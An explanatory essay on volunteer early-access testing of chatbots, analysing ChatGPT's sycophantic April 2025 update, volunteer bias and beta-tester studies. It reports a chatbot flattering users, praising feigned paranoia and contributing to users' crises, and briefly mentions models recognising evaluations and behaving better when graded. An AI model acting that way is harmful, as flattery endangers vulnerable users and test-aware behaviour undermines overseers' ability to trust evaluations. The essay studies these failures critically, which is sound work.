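# Can Volunteer Early-Access Testers Reveal Harms to Vulnerable Users?

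## What early-access testing is and what it would have to show

Early-access testing lets some people use a product before its general release so that its maker can find and fix faults first. Software companies have long done this, calling it beta testing, and AI chatbot companies do it too. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, its maker, OpenAI, said it would sometimes add an opt-in test phase.

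The early-access cohort is the group of people who use a model before its release, here mainly people who chose to join. The target population is everyone the finding should hold for, here everyone who will use the released model. ChatGPT had one billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Any cohort is a tiny part of that population, but pollsters can learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people. The problem arises when the cohort differs from the population in ways that matter. Some chatbot harms fall mainly on people prone to delusion, dependence or suicidal crisis. If those people rarely join tests, a test could go well and the company could still release a model that hurts them.

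### How a chatbot reaches the public

Testing begins inside the company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the routine for ChatGPT updates at that time. Staff first ran the candidate model on stored sets of questions, in offline evaluations that involved no users. Experienced model designers then talked to it in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could stop a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company had added a check before all of these. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

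Outside experts also test models. Some do red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Others assess particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company invites these assessors, offers them pay, binds them with non-disclosure agreements and reviews what they publish. Researchers have also been able to apply through the programme described in OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*. Experts can be useful without resembling ordinary users. In one exercise, biology specialists tried out their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. A psychiatrist could likewise judge on a patient's behalf.

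Ordinary users first use the model in an A/B test, where the company gives some people the new version and others the old one and compares their responses. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how much they used the product. The company chooses who gets the new version, so nobody has to volunteer.

Early-access testers volunteer, but programmes differ in how much the company selects among them. Owners of Android phones can enrol themselves in the test version of the Google app, which Google warns may be unstable. For its Gemini chatbot programme, Google picks testers from applicants, who fill in a form about their profession, how often they use AI tools and which rival chatbots they know. Google opened applications on 15 June 2026, according to Jetstream's *Applications Open* (2026), and Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before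 everyone else?* reports that it wanted "power users" who enjoy trying new technology.

In staged release, which comes last, the company has decided to launch but gives people access in steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways to reduce risk, because a developer who has released a model to a few people can still act if something goes wrong. The company usually decides who gets access first, though not always alone. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview that the company had arranged, at the US government's request, for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users. Whether people pay often affects when they get access, and sometimes which model they get. In August 2026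 OpenAI gave a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol to individual subscribers and made a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free users. However closely OpenAI watched those subscribers, it would have learned little about how Luna behaves with free users.

### Flattery, and who gets hurt

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so a model that confirms a correct sum is not being sycophantic.

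A vulnerable user is someone whose state or circumstances make a given model behaviour more likely to harm them, or make the harm worse. Flattery is one such behaviour, but ordinary advice can be another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked a chatbot how someone can lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. It suggested eating a little less, walking more, weighing yourself once or twice a week, and measuring your waist every two weeks. For most people this advice is harmless and possibly helpful. The researchers then considered it as advice to a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. Regular weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse in someone like her, and the reply mentioned eating disorders in only one line, after all the instructions.

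The teenager was one of a set of fictional profiles that health care and finance professionals wrote for the study. Across that set, replies that scored about 5 out of 7 for safety with a generic user scored about 3 with a highly vulnerable one. Another AI model assigned the scores, and the researchers did not check them against the judgement of clinicians or financial advisers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though a drop is plausible.

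Mental illness further complicates testing because the user's state can change what the model writes. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports simulated conversations in which one copy of a small OpenAI model played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. The title comes from a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Because no human took part, the simulations show how the model tends to adapt, but not what a real patient would do. Still, they suggest that a paranoid tester may see somewhat different behavior from the chatbot than a calm one would.

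Vulnerability also doesn't always show beforehand. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) opens with the case of a man named Torres, who had no history of mental illness. Within weeks of talking to a chatbot, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A recruiter looking for testers at risk of delusion would have had no reason to pick him.

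### Three questions a test may answer

Whether a cohort is good enough depends on what the company wants to learn from it.

Early-access testing may be used to find out whether a behaviour occurs at all, such as whether the new model ever encourages someone to stop taking their medication. One genuine transcript is enough to show that it does, whether or not the tester who produced it resembles anybody else. A cohort therefore needs variety and time more than it needs to be representative, because somebody has to raise the subject in a way that brings the behaviour out and keep going for long enough. Finding no such transcript is much weaker evidence that the behaviour doesn't occur. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still not be low when a red team identifies none, and that the make-up of the team affects what it finds. The same should apply to volunteers. If a model gives paranoid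 responses mainly to paranoid users, ten thousand calm testers could easily miss the problem.

A company may instead want to know the new model's average effect, meaning the average difference between what happens to people with the new version and what would have happened to them with the old one. Measuring this requires a comparison group, which a volunteer phase lacks if everybody gets the new model and sends in comments. The company could run an A/B test among its volunteers, assigning the two versions at random, and get a fair estimate of the average effect on volunteers. But random assignment only makes the two halves of the cohort alike. For the estimate to carry over to the target population, the cohort must also match that population in whatever traits change the size of the effect.

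The company may instead want to know the effect on a particular group, such as people with a history of psychosis. The cohort must then include enough members of that group to tell an effect from chance. The company also has to know who they are and measure the harm in question. Chat logs will not always identify them. Nothing in the recovering teenager's question about losing weight distinguished the teenager from anyone else who might ask it.

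A test cohort can estimate the average rating accurately and still miss harm to a small group. In the ratings by Kempermann and colleagues, GPT-5's health advice averaged 5.36 out of 7 for users of low vulnerability, 4.54 for medium and 3.03 for high. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 in every 100 users are of low vulnerability, 28 of medium and 2 of high. The average over all users is then 5.08. A cohort with two more users of medium vulnerability in place of the two highly vulnerable ones would average 5.11. Nobody would delay a launch over a difference of 0.03 points. Yet among a billion users, the group missing from the cohort would be 20 million people, for whom the same advice rates as somewhat unsafe.

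### Where the cohort parts from the population

Early-access testing misses people at three points: when the company chooses whom to invite, when those people decide whether to accept, and when testers either stay and report or fail to.

Who joins a test depends largely on who is invited. A call for power users leaves out people who open a chatbot twice a month, and a preview for trusted organisations leaves out private individuals. The questions on an application form matter too, since a company can balance its cohort only on traits it knows about. Google Labs, which runs a tester programme, asks applicants about their age group, gender, education, work, languages, the software they use and their motives for using generative AI, but not about their mental health. There are decent privacy reasons for not asking, but it means Google could not tell from the answers whether people with a history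 of psychosis were missing.

People then decide whether to accept. Those who volunteer presumably have some spare time, like new things and are patient with faults. OpenAI said its planned phase was for users "interested in giving us direct feedback", and Google Labs asks its testers to agree to give honest, constructive feedback. People in poor mental health may stay away, but they may also have more reason than most to want a chatbot that works well for them. We can only find out whether they take part from data on who volunteers.

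Finally, some testers stay and report while others drop out or say nothing. This kind of selection also affects A/B tests. Their users did not volunteer, but ratings still come only from those who choose to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Usage records include users who don't give ratings, but they are hard to interpret, because long daily conversations may mean that someone finds the model helpful or that they have become dependent on it.

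Volunteer bias is the error that arises when people who choose to take part differ from those who don't in traits that change how large an effect is. These traits are called effect modifiers. A history of anorexia is an effect modifier for diet advice, and proneness to delusion probably is one for a model that agrees with everything. If testers own more gadgets than other people, but owning gadgets doesn't change how flattery affects a person, that difference doesn't bias the estimated effect of flattery.

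The preference for flattery seems to vary with who is asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared datasets in which people had picked the best of several replies, focusing on cases where the user had made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website, favoured the more validating reply by 23 percentage points, while annotators sampled across five countries for another project favoured the less validating reply by 2 points. The two projects also used different example conversations and presented the task differently, so the choice of people cannot explain the whole gap. But a company that relied only on the open website would have misjudged what the other group wanted.

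How much a company can correct for volunteer bias depends on overlap, the condition that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being in the cohort. If vulnerable users join less often than others, a statistician can give more weight to the results from those who do join. This works only if they respond to the model much as the absent ones would, and if the company knows which testers they are. Weighting can't make up for people who had no chance of joining. For example, a programme that admits only power users excludes anyone who first turns to a chatbot during a suicidal crisis.

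## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and the planned volunteer test phase

OpenAI proposed its volunteer phase after a failed April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company published a long review of what had gone wrong, and journalists later interviewed employees who knew how the decision was made. These accounts are detailed enough to judge what volunteers would have changed.

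### The update, day by day

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company made the April 2025 update, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers produced many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. The company chose a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. Employees called the version that performed best in the test "HH".

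OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For HH, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

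OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

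OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery until it could replace the model. In a post that appears in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025), OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin at first blamed the update's original system prompt. In its later review, OpenAI mainly blamed training. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short statement on Tuesday night and the long review on Friday 2 May.

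### Why the checks let HH through

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, where a model copies the user's mood or views, but it had not made their work part of the launch process, though it could have. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that OpenAI was still developing one.

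According to OpenAI, some expert testers in the "vibe check" said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more damaging account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI has a reason to understate the warning, and the anonymous employees may have reasons to exaggerate it. In both accounts, people who had talked to the model at length objected to it before launch, and the company overruled them.

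OpenAI overruled them because of the A/B test. Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI has not said how it chose these users, and has described their number only as small. They may well have differed from other users in some way that mattered. But the main problem was that none of the test's measures penalised flattery. Someone who enjoys praise clicks thumbs-up, picks the warmer of two replies and returns the next day, all of which improve the model's score. If most people like being flattered, a perfectly representative sample would also have favoured HH, and would have given OpenAI more confidence in the result.

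The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, then used thumbs-up clicks to help decide whether the result was good. A fault in that signal would therefore distort the training and go undetected in the test. Choosing the best-liked of several candidates then favoured the one that had learned the most user-pleasing behaviour, including flattery.

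### What volunteers would have added

A volunteer phase would have given OpenAI comments in the testers' own words. OpenAI can't tell from a thumbs-up whether an answer helped the user or made them feel clever, or from a thumbs-down that the last forty replies all opened with a compliment. Testers asked for direct feedback can explain both. Volunteers would also have used HH as their ordinary chatbot for a while, which is closer to what the public did that weekend than comparing two replies side by side.

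Volunteers would quite likely have caught HH. The public noticed the flattery quickly, but that is imperfect evidence, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and a tiny fraction of them could fill Reddit with complaints. People who saw one screenshot also knew what to look for in their own chats. But the flattery was common and crude enough that even a few hundred attentive users should have noticed it. Not all of them would have disliked HH. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a public Q&A that some users had appreciated its outgoing, emoji-rich style, especially for brainstorming.

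Volunteers may also find replies that would be dangerous for somebody else. The user who feigned paranoia did this within days, apparently without being paranoid. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports similar tricks described by ordinary Reddit users. Some gave ChatGPT business ideas they knew were bad, some pretended to be a different person, and some asked rival chatbots the same question. Such testers can expose a behaviour whatever their own state of mind, as long as it appears in a conversation short enough to fake.

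Feedback from volunteers would not have fixed how OpenAI made the decision. The company already had qualitative feedback from people it trusted, and it set that feedback aside because the metrics were good. If volunteers had also complained, managers would have faced the same choice, only with more negative feedback. The remedy is a rule about which evidence takes priority, and OpenAI adopted one in the same review. It committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

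In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short volunteer phase would not have corrected this mistake either, because even thoughtful feedback from a tester who spends a week with a new model is short-term.

### The milder version that stayed

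OpenAI described the model it went back to as an earlier version with more balanced responses. Employees called this late-March version GG, and it was again the default for hundreds of millions of people a day. Altman had just criticised it, along with the update that replaced it, when he posted on Sunday night that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had become too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding.

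Enthusiasts appear to notice mild flattery as well as the blatant kind, since they complained about GG within four weeks of its release on 27 March. Crouse (2025) reported these complaints in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* on 22 April, two days before OpenAI began to release HH. In Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes, users called the model relentlessly chipper and "cheesy", and objected that it didn't push back on even their worst ideas. They described GG's flattery accurately but objected less loudly than they later did to HH, and OpenAI left GG in place.

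The trouble seems to be that the complaint was about flattery, which is only an irritation to someone who uses ChatGPT for code or email. A company can reasonably accept some irritation in exchange for better mathematics, but it could not so easily have accepted reports of people losing touch with reality. Such reports existed, or soon would. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had signed up for help with schoolwork, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and he took his own life in April.

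These crises can't simply be attributed to GG, because some conversations began before its release or continued after it, and nobody has published a comparison of how often crises occurred under each version. But the overlap in time shows that users could be getting into serious trouble while using a model that its critics mostly found annoying.

In March 2025, Altman and other company leaders began to receive strange emails from some of the affected users. The writers were delighted with ChatGPT, felt that it understood them better than any human had, and believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, and the chief strategy officer later said this was how the company had noticed the behaviour. In a volunteer phase, the same messages would have arrived as praise. A vulnerable tester's feedback might therefore help a good deal, but only if somebody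 read it as a possible symptom as well as a rating.

Reddit posts are a larger example of users revealing something without reporting it as a fault. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They used software to sort the posts by topic and tracked each topic's share over time. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month of HH. Both trends turned upward around 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out, which suggests that GG and HH came partway through a longer change.

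The researchers then ran a statistical test on the posts in chronological order, as if monitoring them live, to detect when therapy posts grew more common. The earliest alarm came on 29 October 2024, six months before HH. People who post on Reddit tend to be younger, more male, whiter and more educated than the public, but the trend still appeared in this unrepresentative group of volunteers.

The result is encouraging but has several limitations. The researchers knew in hindsight which topic to watch. When they used topic categories learned only from the forum's first months, the alarm never went off. A growing share of posts about therapy shows that people are using ChatGPT for therapy more, or talking about it more, but doesn't show that this hurts them. A fifth of the therapy posts were personal stories of ChatGPT's good effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Even with the right categories,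 the alarm went off more than five months after GPT-4o's release. A test phase before an update would have to be very long to catch a change that slow, and it would need something to compare the change with.

Some vulnerable users do notice the problem. Noshin and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user with health anxiety who complained that ChatGPT kept the worry going by supplying illness statistics without question. They also found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought and valued affirming replies. Because they searched for posts using 73 words related to flattery, they mostly found people who had already recognised it, and the study can't show what share of vulnerable users would. Unreliable memory also makes it harder for users to compare versions. One commenter recalled the April 2025 release as objective and said the flattery began in May, roughly the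 reverse of what users had said at the time.

OpenAI saw more clearly what attached users wanted when it replaced GPT-4o, the flattering model, with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts from the following week that expressed hatred of a product version, dissatisfaction at losing GPT-4o or distress about missing conversations. At least 406 of these (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, although OpenAI's economists had classed only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social and emotional talk. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

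If OpenAI had recruited some of these attached users to try GPT-5 before its release, it would have had the vulnerable testers that most cohorts lack. Many of them would have told OpenAI to keep the old model. Their answers would have been sincere and useful for planning the changeover, but the model they preferred could have been the less safe one for them. Recruiting vulnerable people therefore solves only part of the problem if the company still asks testers which version they like.

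### What became of the "alpha" phase

In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised to expand "ways for more users to test and give direct feedback before deployment". In its review three days later, OpenAI said it planned to introduce, "in some cases", "an additional opt-in 'alpha' phase in testing" to hear from "users interested in giving us direct feedback prior to launch". The company did not say how many testers it wanted, how it would choose them, how long they would have, or whether their objections could stop a launch.

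There appears to be no public record that OpenAI ever ran this phase, or of who took part or what they found. A small trial under a confidentiality agreement could have gone unreported. But OpenAI had announced the idea as part of its response to a public embarrassment, so it would have had good reason to mention the phase if it had caught a bad update.

OpenAI has also used the word "alpha" in other contexts, which makes the record easy to misread. In 2023, as TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha* explains, people could join a waitlist to try plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. The form asked how they used ChatGPT and whether they would be willing to give feedback. By that December, the name referred to a trial of the interface in other languages, which users could join by setting their browser to a supported language and clicking a banner. In 2025, some "alpha models"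 briefly became visible in ChatGPT. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* describes them as experimental agents, meaning versions that carry out tasks, and suggests that OpenAI exposed them by accident. These trials show that OpenAI knows how to recruit volunteers through ChatGPT itself, but they tested features, and none had the purpose that the company described in May 2025.

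OpenAI's 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 for trusted partners was nearly the opposite of an opt-in phase. OpenAI said in *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* that individual users were not eligible and that there was no public application or waitlist. It did not guarantee a place to organisations with earlier "alpha access". The preview also left out ChatGPT. Partners used the models through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, or through an interface for software developers. They could report errors and blocked requests, but they would have had little chance to see how the model talks to a lonely or deluded person at home.

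### Launch checks since 2025, and the lawsuits

OpenAI's volunteer phase was one of several promises, and others addressed the April 2025 failure more directly. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. Jang said the company was building finer measures of sycophancy, because an affirming reply is not the same as an uncritical one.

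In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and a brief volunteer trial would tend to miss them too. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

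The company still valued the measure that had favoured HH. Also in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A business has good reason to count how many people return to its product, but the company now had to heed its sycophancy evaluations under the same pressure that had led it to override the vibe check.

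OpenAI has announced some relevant changes to its 2026 models but has given few figures. When it released the retuned GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT subscribers on 6 August, it said the model "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". It also reported that replies containing a factual error were 68% less common than with an earlier model on a set of financial, medical and legal questions. It gave no comparable figure for sycophancy or emotional reliance, so the announcement does not show whether Sol flatters people less than its predecessors did.

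OpenAI was more specific about users it believes to be under 18. It trained the model to avoid romantic roleplay with them, to avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, and to encourage contact with trusted people when a teenager may need support. It also added evaluations of how its models perform for this age group. These measures address emotional reliance fairly directly, but they would not have covered the adults in the Times's cases.

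A stored test can also make a model look better than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its next major model, to add cautions about its alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI warned that a model that shows no failures in these tests may still be unreliable in other settings. It also discussed cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, conversations that volunteers start for their own purposes have an advantage over prepared questions, because they are ordinary use and so look like it.

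In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, issued successive releases with insufficient safety testing, and used sycophancy to increase engagement and build dependence. Counting Florida, which sued in June 2026, nine states are pursuing similar claims in their own courts. A California proceeding combines many of the earlier private suits, and the group behind four of the new ones expects them to join it. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the October complaints. After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.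 The complaints are still allegations, and they do not establish what OpenAI's tests found or missed.

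## Beta testers compared with ordinary software users

Software companies ran beta tests for decades before chatbots existed, but few have let researchers compare their testers with their other users. One exception is ESET, a security software company that had more than 100 million users at the time of the study. In *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018) examined whether people who tried ESET's Windows product early resembled those who installed the finished version.

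### How ESET found its testers

Anyone who filled in a questionnaire could download ESET's test version, and ESET applied no selection criteria. Testers got the software free and early, and ESET wanted them to report bugs and suggest improvements. Because the programme was open to anyone, differences between testers and other users mostly reflect who wanted to join. In a programme like Google's, where the company looks for power users, its preferences would also affect who takes part.

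The researchers collected records of 87,896 installations by testers between June and December 2015, and 536,275 by regular users between January and March 2016. Each record included the computer's processor, memory, operating system and country. After they removed ESET staff and apparent duplicates, 77,028 testers' devices and 499,142 regular users' devices remained.

At the end of the installation, ESET offered a voluntary questionnaire about age, gender, education, computer skills and privacy, with no reward for answering. It drew at least one answer from 6,008 testers and 27,751 regular users, or 7.8% and 5.6% of the devices that remained after data cleaning. The researchers then discarded answers from anyone who spent less than six seconds on a screen with two questions, or less than seven on a screen with three. This affected 30% of respondents.

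With half a million records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also reported effect sizes. For categories such as continent, they used Cramér's V, which is 0 if two groups have the same mix and 1 if they have no category in common. With two groups, V = √(χ²/N), where N is the number of records and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if both groups had the same mix. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. For averages, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, for which the conventional thresholds are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

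| Trait | Testers | Regular users | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit system | 35.3% | 34.5% | V = 0.006 |
| Memory | More with 2 GB or less | More with 2–4 GB | V = 0.019 |
| Processor | More low-end | More upper-middle | V = 0.045 |
| Windows version | More on Windows 8 and 10 | More on Windows 7 | V = 0.058 |
| Continent | More in Europe and South America | More in Asia, Africa and Oceania | V = 0.261 |
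| Gender | Mostly men | Mostly men, but more women than among testers | V = 0.099 |
| IT technician | More | Fewer | V = 0.110 |
| Average age | 33.0 | 35.7 | d = 0.195 |
| Own computer skill, from 1 to 6 | 4.46 | 4.18 | d = 0.200 |
| Belief that computers are safe, from 1 to 6 | 4.10 | 3.90 | d = 0.111 |
| Sensitivity about privacy, from 1 to 6 | 4.76 | 4.81 | d = 0.037 |

### Similar computers, different people

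Testers' computers were, if anything, slightly less powerful than other users'. But testers moved to new versions of Windows sooner. More of them had Windows 10, even though the researchers collected testers' records months before other users', when people had had less time to upgrade.

The researchers also compared ESET's testers with its regular users on four features combined: processor speed, memory, Windows version, and whether the system was 32-bit or 64-bit. They found 116 combinations, and testers had 102 of them. The other 14 accounted for only 52 regular users' devices, about one in 10,000, so the testers overlapped almost completely with regular users on these features.

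The groups differed much more in where they lived. In Iran lived 16.2% of regular users but 3.0% of testers, and the United States had 10.1% of regular users but 2.0% of testers. Mexico was the most common country among testers, at 7.4%, but fewer than 2% of regular users lived there. The study covered only English-language installations, so it left out anyone who had installed ESET in Spanish or Persian. A chatbot company whose testers and users live in such different places could easily fail to notice that its model recommends a crisis line that doesn't exist in a user's country.

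The personal differences look small by comparison. If self-rated skill follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen tester would rate themselves above a randomly chosen regular user about 56% of the time, against 50% if the groups were the same. Stavova and colleagues concluded that testers represented regular users reasonably well and that no segment was largely under-represented. They thought ESET could keep admitting everyone, but that a smaller company with few testers should choose them more carefully. They warned of a software company in the 1990s that tested its product at a single site and adapted it so closely to that site that other organisations wouldn't buy it.

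Their conclusion is fair for most of the traits they measured, but there was at least one clear gap. The questionnaire reached 109 regular users who were college-educated women aged 71 to 80, but no testers in that group. If the group had been as common among testers as among regular users, there would have been about 25.

A small difference in averages can also mean a large difference at the extremes, where the most vulnerable users are. If testers scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than other users on a measure of proneness to delusion, and scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the effect would count as small. Yet only 1.4% of testers would exceed a level that 2.3% of other users exceeded, so the cohort would include about 40% fewer people at greatest risk than a similar-sized group of other users.

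The ESET study did not measure loneliness, mental health or any similar trait, so we don't know whether its testers differed in this way. Its closest questions were about how skilled people felt with computers and how safe they thought computers were, but someone who feels skilled with computers can still be prone to delusion.

The researchers acknowledged that the people who answered the questionnaire had selected themselves. Testers who answered had volunteered twice, first for the test and then for the questionnaire. To address this, the researchers showed that people who answered had much the same mix of computers as people who didn't, with every V below 0.034. But this similarity is little evidence that the two groups had similar personalities, because testers and regular users also had much the same mix of computers and still differed in other ways. Regular users who fill in a form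 to help a software company are probably more like beta testers than regular users who skip it. If so, the questionnaire understates how unusual testers are.

Mozilla had the same difficulty with its Firefox browser. It surveyed people using the test version of Firefox 4 to learn which kinds of user it still needed to recruit, and about 7% of them replied. When only 3% of users opted in to sending performance data, Mozilla asked whether their measurements would hold for everyone else. It could check this better than ESET could, because nearly every copy of Firefox also sent a few basic facts, including how long the browser took to restore the user's last session. Restore time is a measure of performance, so Mozilla could compare the two groups on something close to what it wanted to know. A chatbot company could similarly compare how long volunteers and other users spend talking to the model,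 or how often they talk to it in the middle of the night.

### Why matching computers works better for crashes

ESET's open approach suits the faults its testers were most likely to find. A program that crashes on computers with too little memory will do so whatever the owner's job or state of mind. If testers have the same mix of computers as everyone else, their crash rate should therefore be close to that of all users. But the risk from diet advice depends on the person, so a teenager recovering from anorexia would be at risk on any computer.

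Crashes are also easier to count, because a program can record and report one without the user's help. A company has no equally clear signal that a user has become deluded.

However, even crashes depend partly on how people use their computers. In *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011) studied crashes and freezes among millions of Windows users. Of the 18 characteristics of use they examined, they found that five mattered most: how many applications someone ran, whether the computer's manufacturer had installed Windows, whether Windows was 64-bit, and whether the user belonged to either of two language or regional groups. Beta testers differed from later users in all five. Adjusting for these differences made predictions of quality after release about 59% more accurate.

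This shows that companies can correct for an unrepresentative group of volunteers if, like Microsoft, they have data on the relevant traits for both testers and ordinary users. ESET's four hardware features include only one of the five relevant traits, the 64-bit system, so a near-perfect match on hardware could still have produced a poor forecast of crashes. For a chatbot, the relevant traits would include proneness to delusion, which companies do not routinely measure in either group.

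### The Windows update that deleted files

A fault can also depend on something about the computer that nobody thought to compare between testers and ordinary users. Microsoft's Windows 10 October 2018 Update deleted some people's personal files because of how they had arranged their folders.

Microsoft had tried the update on volunteers in its Windows Insider Program, who install unfinished versions of Windows and report problems through an app called Feedback Hub. *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (Liles and Mauceri, 2019) reports that hundreds of thousands of Insiders were running the newest version a few months after the incident. Different groups of Insiders received new builds at different times. The log in *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (Microsoft, 2018) shows that the fastest group got the final build on 18 September and the slower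 group on 20 September. The Release Preview group, which was supposed to try nearly finished versions, got it on 2 October, the same day as the public.

Microsoft stopped the release after two days. Until then, it had offered the update only to people who clicked "check for updates", so even the update's first public users were self-selected.

Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains the fault. Windows keeps documents, pictures and other personal files in standard folders, and users can choose a different location for them, a feature Microsoft calls Known Folder Redirection. Redirecting a folder doesn't always move the files already in it. After the previous update, in April, people who had redirected their folders complained of extra, empty copies, so Microsoft wrote code to remove them. Combined with another change, this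 code deleted the old folders even when they still had files in them.

People could lose files in three situations:

- They had redirected a folder to a different drive, perhaps because the first was full, and some files had stayed behind.
- They had redirected a folder to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and had not moved the files when Windows offered to.
- They had turned on automatic saving in an early version of OneDrive, which redirected the folder without moving the files already there.

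None of these situations depends on processor speed or memory. Even if Microsoft had matched its Insiders to the public on all four of ESET's features, it would not have known whether enough Insiders had redirected their folders.

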